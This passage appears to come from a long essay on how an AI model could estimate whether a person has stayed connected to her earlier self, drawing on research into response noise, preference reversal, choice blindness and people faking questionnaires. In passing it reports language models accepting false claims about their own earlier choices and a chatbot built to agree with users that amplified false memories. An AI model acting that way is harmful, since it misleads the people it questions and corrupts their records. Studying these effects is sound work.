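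Lower scores are better. An equally well-calibrated estimator that gave some people a 0.9 chance and others a 0.1 chance would score 0.09. An assistant's estimate deserves weight in a decision about the woman's donations only if its score is clearly lower than the one the average person's record would give.

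## Whether the estimate survives a change in how questions are asked

The woman's records will have gaps, which the assistant can try to fill by asking her questions. Her answers will depend partly on the day she is asked, the form of the question and what the assistant has just told her. If any of these differ between the ages of forty-one and sixty-one, the assistant could mistake the resulting difference in her answers for a change in the woman.

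### Noise that looks like change

People often answer the same question differently within a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Participants made 60 of these decisions per session, over a period of up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions.

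The researchers defined response stability as the share of times a participant gave their most common answer to a repeated pair of patients. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times would score 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

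If an assistant has only one answer from each stage, these rates could make the woman appear to have lost between a tenth and a third of her values even if she hadn't changed at all. If she departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time, two of her answers will agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). At 6 per cent, they will agree 89 per cent of the time.

Response stability also overstates the consistency of people who have no settled view. Someone who chose by tossing a coin each time they saw a pair would score about 0.66 on average over six occasions, because one answer always comes up at least half the time.

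A second measure, model stability, concerns how a person weighs the features. For each participant, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the answers from each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients, and calculated how often the predictions agreed beyond what chance would produce:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

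If the predictions agreed for 85 per cent of pairs and chance would produce 50 per cent, model stability would be (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Model stability fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some of the disagreement must come from error in the models, since 60 answers are few for estimating eight weights.

The two measures usually agreed, but not always. Keswani and colleagues classed 55 people as unstable in their responses but stable in their models. If the woman were like them, a different answer to one charity appeal would mean little. Another 49 people answered the repeated pairs consistently while their models shifted. An assistant that repeated a few familiar questions could miss this kind of change.

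The researchers also distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or wandering attention, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Participants with steady answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting bored. Their choices fit both explanations, so someone would have to ask them for their reasons to find out which is right.

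An assistant estimating connectedness needs to know whether a change lasted, rather than whether it was legitimate. If a dishonest campaign persuaded the woman to stop caring about famine, we might call the change illegitimate, but she would still have lost the value. Asking her again over several weeks would help to show whether the loss lasted, and would supply the comparison with uneventful periods that the surveys behind HorizonBench lacked.

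### Correcting for unreliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is not random error. Psychologists often estimate it by measuring the same people twice, before they have had much time to change. Random error weakens the correlation between two measurements, and a standard formula reverses the effect:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

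Suppose the correlation between the woman's value ratings at forty-one and at sixty-one is 0.60. If both sets of ratings have a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. If both have a reliability of 0.90, it is 0.67. The same observed correlation could therefore mean that she has changed fairly little or quite a lot.

The formula assumes that the errors at the two ages are unrelated to each other and to her true values. If she exaggerates her generosity in the same way both times, the shared error can make the observed correlation too high, and the correction will then raise it further. The formula also assumes that the reliability estimates are accurate. If she answers the same questions twice in an afternoon, she may remember and repeat her first answers, so the reliability will look too high and the correction will be too small. Inaccurate inputs can also produce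 a corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. For example, with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.60 becomes 1.10.

The earlier reliability is the bigger problem, because nobody can question her again at forty-one. If the later reliability is 0.75 and the earlier one could be anything from 0.60 to 0.90, the corrected correlation is between 0.73 and 0.89. An assistant that expects to need an estimate in twenty years should therefore ask its first questions twice, so that it can estimate their reliability at the time.

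A component score is a share, not a correlation, so it needs a different correction. Suppose the assistant asks yes-or-no questions about her values, she departs from her usual answer with probability *e*, and losing a value reverses her usual answer. If she has kept a share *k* of her values, the share of matching answers will be

$$k\,[1 - 2e(1-e)] + (1-k)\,[2e(1-e)]$$

If 66 per cent of her answers match, *k* is 0.71 when *e* is 0.06, 0.75 when *e* is 0.10, and 0.94 when *e* is 0.20. All three error rates are within the range from the kidney study, so the assistant has to measure her error rate instead of using an average.

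Neither correction helps with an error that pushes her answers in the same direction every time. Repeating a loaded question, for example, will produce very consistent answers with the same bias.

### When the procedure reverses the answer

Theories of rational choice usually assume procedure invariance, which means that a person's preference between two options doesn't depend on how it is elicited. If you prefer one painting to another, you should choose it when offered both and also put a higher price on it.

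In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed that people often violate this assumption. In one pair of bets, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they considered each bet separately and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

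The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they later put a higher price on the riskier one. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6 per cent of the time. Carelessness would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because students who reversed had reported original preferences as strong as those of students who were consistent.

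Reversals also occurred when 14 students played for real money, and among casino patrons in Las Vegas, as Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. One student's answers in an interview with Lichtenstein show why repetition doesn't solve the problem. He chose the safer of two bets three times out of three and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550 points. His choices alone, or his prices alone, would have made his preference look stable. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

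Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, whereas people making a choice have no such starting point. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, attributed most reversals to a failure of procedure invariance, especially to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large prize. More generally, the weight someone gives to each feature of an option can depend on how they have to respond, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) called contingent weighting in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*.

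Contingent weighting could make the woman seem to have changed when she hasn't. Suppose she judges uses of her money by how many people they help and how close those people are to her. On these two features, famine relief scores 9 and 2, and her grandchildren's school fees score 2 and 8. Suppose also that the number of people gets a weight of 0.6 when she names an amount to give, since both are figures, but only 0.4 when she chooses between causes:

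| Procedure | Famine relief | School fees | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an amount | 0.6(9) + 0.4(2) = 6.2 | 0.6(2) + 0.4(8) = 4.4 | Famine relief |
| Choosing between them | 0.4(9) + 0.6(2) = 4.8 | 0.4(2) + 0.6(8) = 5.6 | School fees |

If an AI assistant compares the amounts in a woman's bank records at forty-one with the choices she makes in a conversation at sixty-one, it will report that her grandchildren have replaced famine relief as her priority, even though each method would have given the same result at both ages.

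Some psychologists conclude more broadly that people assemble preferences when asked for them instead of retrieving them from a stable store. Wu (2026) summarises this view in *Aligning to Illusions*. Taken to the extreme, it would leave the assistant with very little to measure, because the woman would have had no preference at forty-one to keep or lose. But people may construct their answers out of things that last. The woman may have to decide on the spot whether she would rather fund a well or a clinic, but she can draw on years of thinking if the assistant asks whether hunger matters. The kidney study fits this weaker version, since people were more consistent when they found a choice easy.

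The assistant should therefore be cautious about listing a ranking as one of her values at forty-one unless more than one procedure produces it. If she ranked famine relief above another cause when naming amounts but below it when choosing between them, she may have had no settled ranking of the two, though she could still have cared deeply about both.

### Measures that share a name

Procedures can also give different results because they measure different things under the same name. The largest body of evidence on this concerns willingness to take risks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people and 358 measures, which it sorted into three categories. In propensity measures, people report how willing they are to take risks. In frequency measures, they report how often they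 do risky things such as drinking or gambling. In behavioural measures, they do a task, such as choosing between lotteries.

| Type of measure | Average reliability | Average correlation with others of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The reliability of frequency measures ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. An assistant therefore can't assume that conduct is a better or worse basis for an estimate than self-description, because that depends on the kind of conduct.

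Measures of different types hardly agreed at all, with average correlations of about 0.1 or less. Low reliability explains little of this. Bagaïni and colleagues found that it accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed, while whether two measures concerned the same area of life, such as investment or health, accounted for 11.2 per cent. The correction for unreliability leads to a similar conclusion. If a propensity measure and a behavioural one correlate at 0.1, then

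$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.26$$

This is only a rough check because it uses averages from many different studies. But even without random error, the two kinds of measure would apparently have little in common.

One possible reason is that how often people take risks depends on opportunity as well as appetite. Even a reckless person can't drive dangerously without a car. Lottery tasks may also test a person's arithmetic. So if the assistant had the woman's own description of her attitude to risk at forty-one and only her investments at sixty-one, it couldn't tell whether she had become more cautious. The same probably applies to generosity. Saying that she cares about strangers, giving to them every month and dividing an imaginary sum in a questionnaire are three different things, and the assistant should compare each only with the same measure at another age.

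### Asking people how connected they feel

A simpler method might be to ask the woman directly how connected she feels to her earlier self. Researchers have several ways of asking this kind of question, though most concern the future. Bartels and Rips (2010), in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, asked 39 students to think about their personality, beliefs, values, goals and similar characteristics, and then to rate how connected they were to the person they expected to be in the future, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). In a second study, 28 students instead adjusted the overlap between two circles on a screen. The average ratings were similar, which is some evidence that switching from numbers to pictures doesn't matter much.

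The choice of words seems to matter more. *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow* (Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues, 2009) used seven pairs of circles, from no overlap to almost complete overlap. Students picked the pair that showed how *similar* they felt to themselves in ten years, and then the pair that showed how *connected* they felt. When 65 of them answered again at least a week later, their first and second answers to each item correlated at 0.66. The two items correlated with each other at only 0.47 in the first survey. Correcting for unreliability raises this to 0.47/0.66, or 0.71, which is still below 1, so people seem to distinguish feeling similar from feeling connected.

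Ratings also mean different things to different people. Bartels and Rips point out that one person may express a large change by dropping 20 points and another by dropping 8. Their results are consistent with this. Within each person's own ratings, the expected drop in connectedness had a strong negative correlation with patience about money, with a median of −0.65. But when the researchers compared different people over the same delay, the correlations ranged only from −0.10 to 0.34. The assistant would therefore do better to compare the woman's ratings of two periods in her own life than to compare her rating with someone else's.

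It is less clear what the ratings measure. Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues asked 40 people whether each of 96 trait words described them now and whether it would describe them in ten years. The share of matching answers correlated at 0.34 with how similar they felt to their future selves, so each accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. Both measures were predictions, and the study did not follow people for ten years to check which traits lasted.

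Felt connectedness can also move when the underlying facts stay the same. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) asked 97 students how easily they could think of reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year. Some were asked about two reasons and others about ten, but none had to list any. Students expected ten reasons to be harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they might change. The ten-reason group rated their connectedness at 4.29 on average, compared with 4.71 for the two-reason group. The difference was about half a standard deviation, although the researchers had not told the groups anything different about how much people change.

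This feeling affects people's choices. The students who considered two reasons were willing to wait 1.8 months longer for a computer to get cheaper. In another of Bartels and Urminsky's experiments, students about to graduate read that graduation would either transform their identity or leave it intact. Those who read that it would transform them wanted an extra $67 on average to wait a year for a gift card, compared with $51 for the others. An assistant that opened with a remark about how much people change after forty could have a similar effect on the woman.

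Conversation with an AI can also raise the feeling. In *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 92 adults answered questions about their lives and hopes, then talked to a chatbot for seven to ten minutes. For three-quarters of them, the chatbot played the person they might be in thirty years, with invented memories based on their answers. It communicated by text, in a clone of the participant's voice, or through a talking portrait aged by software. The other quarter talked to a neutral voice.

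Scores on a questionnaire about continuity with the future self rose by 0.60 in the text group, 0.72 in the voice group and 0.80 in the portrait group, with no significant change in the neutral group. Albrecht and colleagues also looked at parts of the questionnaire separately. All three groups imagined their future selves more vividly than the neutral group did, and the text and voice groups felt more positive about them. But after correction for multiple comparisons, none of the three differed reliably from the neutral group in how similar people felt to their future selves, which is the part of the questionnaire closest to connectedness.

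A ten-minute conversation can't create thirty years of memories and kept intentions. It might lead someone to carry out plans they would otherwise have dropped, which would make them more connected to their later self, but the study measured people only immediately afterwards. The rise it found is therefore better evidence of a change in attitude than of a change in connectedness. The assistant would have a similar problem if it let the woman chat with a digital twin of herself at forty-one and then asked how connected she felt.

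The assistant shouldn't ignore her feelings altogether. She has thoughts and memories that she never wrote in her diary, so a strong sense of distance from her earlier self could reflect something the records missed. The assistant could ask what feels different and look for evidence of it. But it should report her rating separately from the three component scores. Otherwise, it would count her general impression of her memories, plans and values in addition to the memories, plans and values themselves.

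### Questions that alter the answers

Questioning can also change the thing the assistant is trying to measure. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people, after making an ordinary choice, came to like the chosen option more and the rejected option less, although some researchers dispute the finding. If the assistant often asked the woman to choose between strangers and family, answering might give her a preference that she didn't have before.

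Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has switched their answer. In Wu's first experiment, 50 people read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. On some trials, Wu presented the rejected response on the next page as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 switches. One praised a rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

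Some of these people may have noticed and been too polite to object. In Wu's study, 40 per cent showed some awareness of the switches, and nine people who had never reported a switch later described what had happened. The texts were also unfamiliar, and people had little reason to care which one they had picked.

Similar results occur with moral and political opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each participant's answers. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, making the respondents appear to favour the other side.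 Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes.

The evidence conflicts on whether such changes last. According to Wu, the political study shifted how people intended to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily.

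This could happen to the woman by accident. Suppose she said at fifty that she cared about both her family and strangers, but the assistant's summary recorded only her family. Ten years later it says, "You told me that family comes first. Why is that?" She may accept the summary and give excellent reasons. Her sincere answer would then match the assistant's record, and the assistant would have no sign that its own mistake had produced both. It should ask for her current view before mentioning any earlier one, and show her the original words of any earlier view it mentions.

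The model's own judgments can be just as easily swayed. Wu asked 15 language models, most of them now old, to choose the better of two responses, then calmly told them they had picked the other. Nine of the models accepted the false claim no more than 1.5 per cent of the time. But DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent when it had given its choice without reasons. An assistant that asks a model to review an earlier verdict, such as "she has kept this value", should therefore have the model judge the evidence again before showing it the verdict.

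Questioning can also alter memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of a robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, either on a form, to a chatbot with a fixed script, or to a chatbot that used a language model to agree with their answers and elaborate on them. One misleading question mentioned where the robbers dropped off their car, though they had arrived on foot. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later.

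| Group | False memories, same day | False memories, one week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading details. The last chatbot produced the most false memories, and a week later the people who had talked to it were still more confident in theirs than the control group was in its own. But the researchers had instructed it to reinforce whatever people said. The scripted chatbot, which offered no feedback, did not produce significantly more false memories than the form on the first day. So the design of the conversation seems to matter more than whether a machine asks the questions.

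Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that there was a truck beside the water tank in the refugee camp. If it asks the woman what colour the truck was and then congratulates her on remembering that it was white, she may come to remember a white truck. This false memory wouldn't connect her to her earlier self, because she never saw the truck. But if the assistant checks her account against a log that contains the same mistake, her memory score will go up.

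### A test of the estimate

An assistant could measure how much its estimate depends on how it asks its questions, if it starts early. When the woman is forty-one, it would write 40 questions about her values and keep their wording the same from then on. It would ask each one as a rating, as a choice between two options, and as a topic in open conversation. A separate model would score the conversations without knowing her age or her other answers. At both ages, the assistant would repeat everything two weeks later, in a different order, to measure ordinary variation in her answers. It would never remind her of an earlier answer or comment on a new one.

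The assistant would ask half of the questions, the anchors, every year and the other half only when she is forty-one and sixty-one. If the two halves are similar in content but she appears to have kept far more of the values covered by the anchors, the repeated questioning has probably affected the result. She may have learned stock answers, or the questions may have helped her keep those values.

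For each procedure, the assistant would calculate the distinctive correlation over twenty years and divide it by the correlation over two weeks. If the reliability is the same at both ages, this is the same correction as before. Here are two possible outcomes:

| Procedure | Two weeks apart | Outcome 1: twenty years | Outcome 1: corrected | Outcome 2: twenty years | Outcome 2: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
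| Ratings | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Choices | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Conversation | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

In the first outcome, the raw correlations differ, but the correction removes most of the difference. With 40 values, a correlation of 0.6 has a typical error of about 0.10 even before correction, so the remaining spread of 0.05 is not evidence of a real difference, and the estimate has survived the change of procedure.

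In the second outcome, the estimate has failed. The woman seems almost unchanged when she rates her values and almost unrecognisable when she talks about them, and random error is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Averaging the three results would give 0.57, which doesn't describe any of them. The assistant should report all three and say that it has no single estimate. It could then look for the reason. For example, she may rate values as she thinks she ought to and talk more freely about what occupies her now.

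An assistant that first met her at sixty-one could still run part of the test by comparing each procedure's results with the same old records. It couldn't measure how much her answers had varied at forty-one, so it would have to allow for a wider margin of error.

An estimate can pass this test and still be too imprecise for a particular decision. Suppose the woman has become B, with component scores of 0.25 for memories and 0.50 for intentions, and the weights are 0.2 for memories, 0.2 for intentions and 0.6 for values and traits. The donations continue only if her index is above 0.6, which requires a score above 0.75 for values and traits. If the three procedures put that score at 0.70, 0.78 and 0.84, her index is 0.57, 0.62 or 0.65. Those figures are close enough to describe usefully how much she has changed, but whether the donations continue would depend on which procedure the assistant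 used.

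## How a person could manipulate the estimate

If the woman has become B, her index is 0.63 with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Her donations continue as long as the index is above 0.6. If she wants them to stop, she could claim to have lost one of the eight values and traits she has kept, which would lower the index to 0.57. She could also claim to have forgotten seven of the ten memories she has kept, which would lower it to 0.595. Either lie would take a few minutes of conversation, and the assistant would record a change that never happened.

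### Who gains from which error

Parfit describes a case in which the earlier stage tries to settle the matter in advance. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

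Parfit argues that the wife may still feel bound by her promise even if her middle-aged husband tries to release her from it, although most people think that anyone of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. She made the promise to the young man she married, and if her husband is only a later self of that man, he may have no power to release her.

Suppose the wife uses an estimator to compare her husband with his younger self. He has kept 0.70 of his memories, 0.35 of his intentions and 0.50 of his values and traits, so with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 his index is 0.55. His younger self would have objected to those weights because he thought only his ideals counted, which would make the index 0. Nozick allowed a person's view of himself to help set the weights, but here that would let the young man decide that nobody who disagreed with him about land could be him.

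Even if everyone accepted 0.55, the wife would not know what to do with it. Under the rule that the woman's assistant uses, earlier wishes lose weight as the index falls, so a low score favours the middle-aged man. The wife's reasoning runs the other way, because a low score means that he is not the person she promised. Who gains from an error therefore depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the earlier stage wants | What the later stage wants |
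|---|---|---|
| Earlier wishes count in proportion to the index | A high score, so that the instruction lasts | A low score, to be free of the instruction |
| A later stage can cancel a promise made to the earlier one only if the index is high enough | A low score after any change of heart | A high score, to inherit the power to cancel |
| A promise binds its maker less as the index falls | A high score, so that others will rely on the promise | A low score, to escape the promise |

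Parfit anticipated the objection that people could divide their lives into successive selves whenever it suited them. For example, a man who robbed a bank this morning might say that only his past self did it. Parfit replied that other people could more plausibly say that *he* did it, and that they can often tell when talk of a new self is insincere. An assistant that turns a person's answers into a score also needs a way to detect insincere answers.

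### How easily each proxy moves

People can easily raise or lower a score that relies on their memory reports. The middle-aged Russian could reread his old letters over a few evenings and then describe his youth in detail. The woman, who wants a lower score, only has to say that she doesn't remember.

Someone can also complete an old plan for show. The woman's history of her village might take years in the archives, but a language model could produce a passable one in an afternoon. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people did a real work task knowing whether an AI or a human would judge it. Those who expected an AI judge produced more work, but of lower quality for the amount they produced. They were also more likely to use outside tools such as language models, though this didn't seem to explain the difference. An assistant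 that only checks whether a plan is finished would encourage the same behavior. To lower the score for intentions, she would just not carry out her plans.

If the assistant counts a value as lost when no later record shows it, the woman can make a value appear lost by deleting the later messages that show it. Planting records is a little harder, because a backdated diary entry may not match the file's history. But she could write an entry today, with today's date, about how little she now cares about famine, and it would not look suspicious.

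Arguing about the weights may be the easiest way to manipulate the estimate, because it requires no false statement. If the Russian persuades the estimator to use weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, his index rises from 0.55 to 0.59. He could support those weights by citing the general's flogging, his own sense of himself, or any philosopher who thinks memory matters most, and he might believe the argument himself.

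People also try to guess what a system is looking for. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor because they believe AI particularly values analytical qualities. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI job interviews, 41 Reddit users and 9 interviewees described deliberately using certain keywords. If the woman believes her assistant searches for words such as "famine", she may avoid them, even if she is wrong.

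### Faking a questionnaire

Psychologists have studied faking mostly among job applicants, who want to look good. In one survey cited in *Faking Personality Assessment*, a guide from the test publisher Hogrefe, 32 per cent of respondents admitted exaggerating their good traits on questionnaires and 15 per cent giving false answers. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies that tested the same people with and without something at stake. Their average scores were moderately higher when something was at stake.

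One defence is a forced-choice questionnaire, which makes people choose between statements that sound equally attractive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) found that this format resists faking, but some versions do so much better than others. Faking raised conscientiousness scores by 0.49 standard deviations in the best version and by 1.27 in versions where a higher score on one trait means a lower score on another. The meta-analysis also found that people fake less in real selection than in experiments, where researchers usually tell them to fake.

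This defence would do little against the Russian, because he needs to look like himself at twenty-five, not to look good. If he has his old answers, he can copy them, whatever the format. The closest experimental task is in *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, where participants had to answer as the ideal candidate for three jobs, including security guard and software developer. The researchers scored them by correlating their answers with the ideal profile, much as an assistant would correlate a person's later ratings with her earlier ones. Unlike someone with his old answers, though, the participants had to work out the target profile for themselves.

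Someone who has lost the old answers could ask a language model to reconstruct them. Wilfrid Laurier University's *can a computer outfake a human* reports that GPT-4, now an old model, faked better than 99.6 per cent of students on an easily faked personality test and better than 91.8 per cent on one that was harder to fake. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT in each of two experiments, and found that ChatGPT without coaching did not consistently do better than the adults. But a model with the Russian's letters would have much more to work with than a job description. A digital twin of his younger self would also be an excellent guide to what he should say.

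Researchers have several ways to detect faking. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* uses response times, and notes that faking makes answers to different questions correlate too strongly. In the overclaiming technique, the tester asks about things that don't exist and sees who claims to know them. An assistant could adapt this by asking the Russian about a plausible meeting that never took place. If he claimed to remember it warmly, the assistant should trust his other memories less. However, the question might give him a false memory. A warning can also defeat the method. When Robie and colleagues told ChatGPT about the detection measures, it overclaimed less.

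False alarms are a serious problem for any such test. Suppose 20 people in 100 are faking, and a test flags 60 per cent of them and 10 per cent of honest people. It would flag 12 fakers and 8 honest people, so 40 per cent of the people flagged would be honest. Hogrefe advises treating these signs only as reasons for caution. An assistant would need better evidence than this to accuse the woman of lying about her convictions.

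### Feigned forgetting

Pretending to have forgotten is harder to hide in one respect, because it can produce a score worse than guessing would. Clinicians who suspect that a patient is feigning memory loss can give a test with two possible answers to each question. A patient who remembers nothing will guess and get about half the questions right. A much lower score is hard to explain unless she remembers the answers and is avoiding them.

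The assistant could test the woman on details of the refugee camp that it has never shown her. Did she sleep in a tent or a schoolroom? With 40 such questions, the chance that someone who was only guessing would get 12 or fewer right is

$$P(X \le 12) = \frac{1}{2^{40}}\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{40}{k} \approx 0.008$$

or about 1 in 120. A score that low would be good evidence that she had kept the memories she was denying. With only the eight unshown details from the earlier example, the test is much weaker. Someone guessing would get all eight wrong once in 256 attempts, but would get no more than one right about once in 28.

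The false answers must be as plausible as the true ones. If she slept in a schoolroom but most people would guess a tent, an honest person who had forgotten would have less than an even chance of answering correctly. The assistant could check that the answers are equally plausible by asking strangers the same questions.

The test also catches only people who don't understand it. If the woman tossed a coin for each answer, she would look like someone who had forgotten, so a score near half doesn't prove that a person is honest. The test can't catch the Russian at all, because he claims to remember more than he does.

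A person who feigns forgetting also has to avoid exaggerating. In another task from *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, participants gained points for faking depression or physical complaints convincingly and lost points for showing signs of other disorders. Similarly, if the woman claims to have forgotten most of her forties, the assistant may start to doubt that she is of sound mind, and therefore that her instruction to stop the donations is valid.

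### The cheapest route

Suppose the Russian's wife will let him revoke the document only if his index reaches 0.65. It is 0.55, so he needs another 0.10. Memories and values each have a weight of 0.4, so he has to raise one of those component scores by 0.10/0.4, or 0.25. Suppose that raising a component score from 0 to 1 would cost him 100 for memories and 500 for values, counting his time, effort and risk of exposure, and that the cost rises in a straight line. In general, to raise the index by *d* through a component with weight *w* and full cost *k*, he has to pay

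$$\text{cost} = \frac{d \times k}{w}$$

| Route | Weight | Cost from 0 to 1 | Rise needed in the component | Cost of raising the index by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | 0.4 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Values | 0.4 | 500 | 0.25 | 125 |

If he cares only about these costs, he will fake memories whenever revoking the document is worth more than 25 to him. He will turn to his values only when he has no more memories to fake. For example, if he needed to add 0.20 to the estimate, he could add 0.12 by raising his memory score from 0.70 to 1, at a cost of 30, and the other 0.08 through his values, at a cost of 100.

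The estimator could make cheating harder by giving less weight to whatever is easy to fake. If memories and values had weights of about 0.13 and 0.67 instead, faking either one would take an effort of 75. But those weights would be chosen to deter liars, and might not reflect how much memories and values matter to connectedness. The figures also assume that the estimator judges values largely by conduct. If it relied on a questionnaire, faking values could well take less effort than faking memories.

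This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the law with the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school admitted children on this basis, parents would soon buy books just to get their children admitted, without reading them.

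Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One player, the Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, the Contestant, sees the rule and can change his features at a cost, which he does only if acceptance is worth more to him than that cost. The Jury wants to judge people by their original features, so it should choose its rule with the Contestant's response in mind. For a broad class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible result. For cost functions in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable if P ≠ NP, which is a standard assumption.

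In a simple case, the best response is to raise the threshold. If revoking the document is worth 25 to everyone, nobody gains by faking more than 0.10, so the wife could demand 0.75 instead of 0.65. People whose true index is above 0.65 could still pass, by faking the difference if necessary, and people below it would not find faking worthwhile. The drawback is that a man with a true index of 0.70 would pass only if he cheated, so the rule would wrongly fail people like him who refused to fake.

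The designer would also need to know how hard faking would be for the person and what he stands to gain. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers the more realistic case in which this difficulty varies between people and the designer doesn't know it. People may also misjudge how hard faking would be for them and how likely it is to work, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) examines.

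Experimental evidence shows that people adapt their behaviour to what they believe an algorithm measures. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. They told some participants that the algorithm paid most attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it paid most attention to how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second, although the player chose every song at random. Behaviour also changed when people expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour in similar ways on real platforms, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

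Most of these people wanted the algorithm to understand them, or at least to serve them well, and weren't trying to deceive anyone. But their behaviour now depended on what they believed about the system as well as on what they liked. Once the woman knows how her assistant estimates connectedness, everything she writes to it may have the same problem.

### What the defences cost

To guard against this, the assistant could rely on records she made before she knew what they would be used to decide. Her letters from the years before she had the assistant are unlikely to be part of a scheme to influence it. But they mostly help show what she valued then, and the assistant also has to know what she values now. Even the earlier records need some care, because by the time she gave the famine-relief instruction, she had a motive to describe her conviction as essential to her, just as the Russian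 did.

A log that nobody can alter would prevent deletion and backdating, but it would considerably reduce privacy. The assistant would have to keep decades of letters, including other people's confidences, even if the person asked it to destroy them. People have good reasons, unrelated to the estimate, for burning old diaries. If the person may delete records, the assistant should at least leave the missing items out of its calculation and widen the estimate's range, so that deletion makes the estimate less certain without lowering it.

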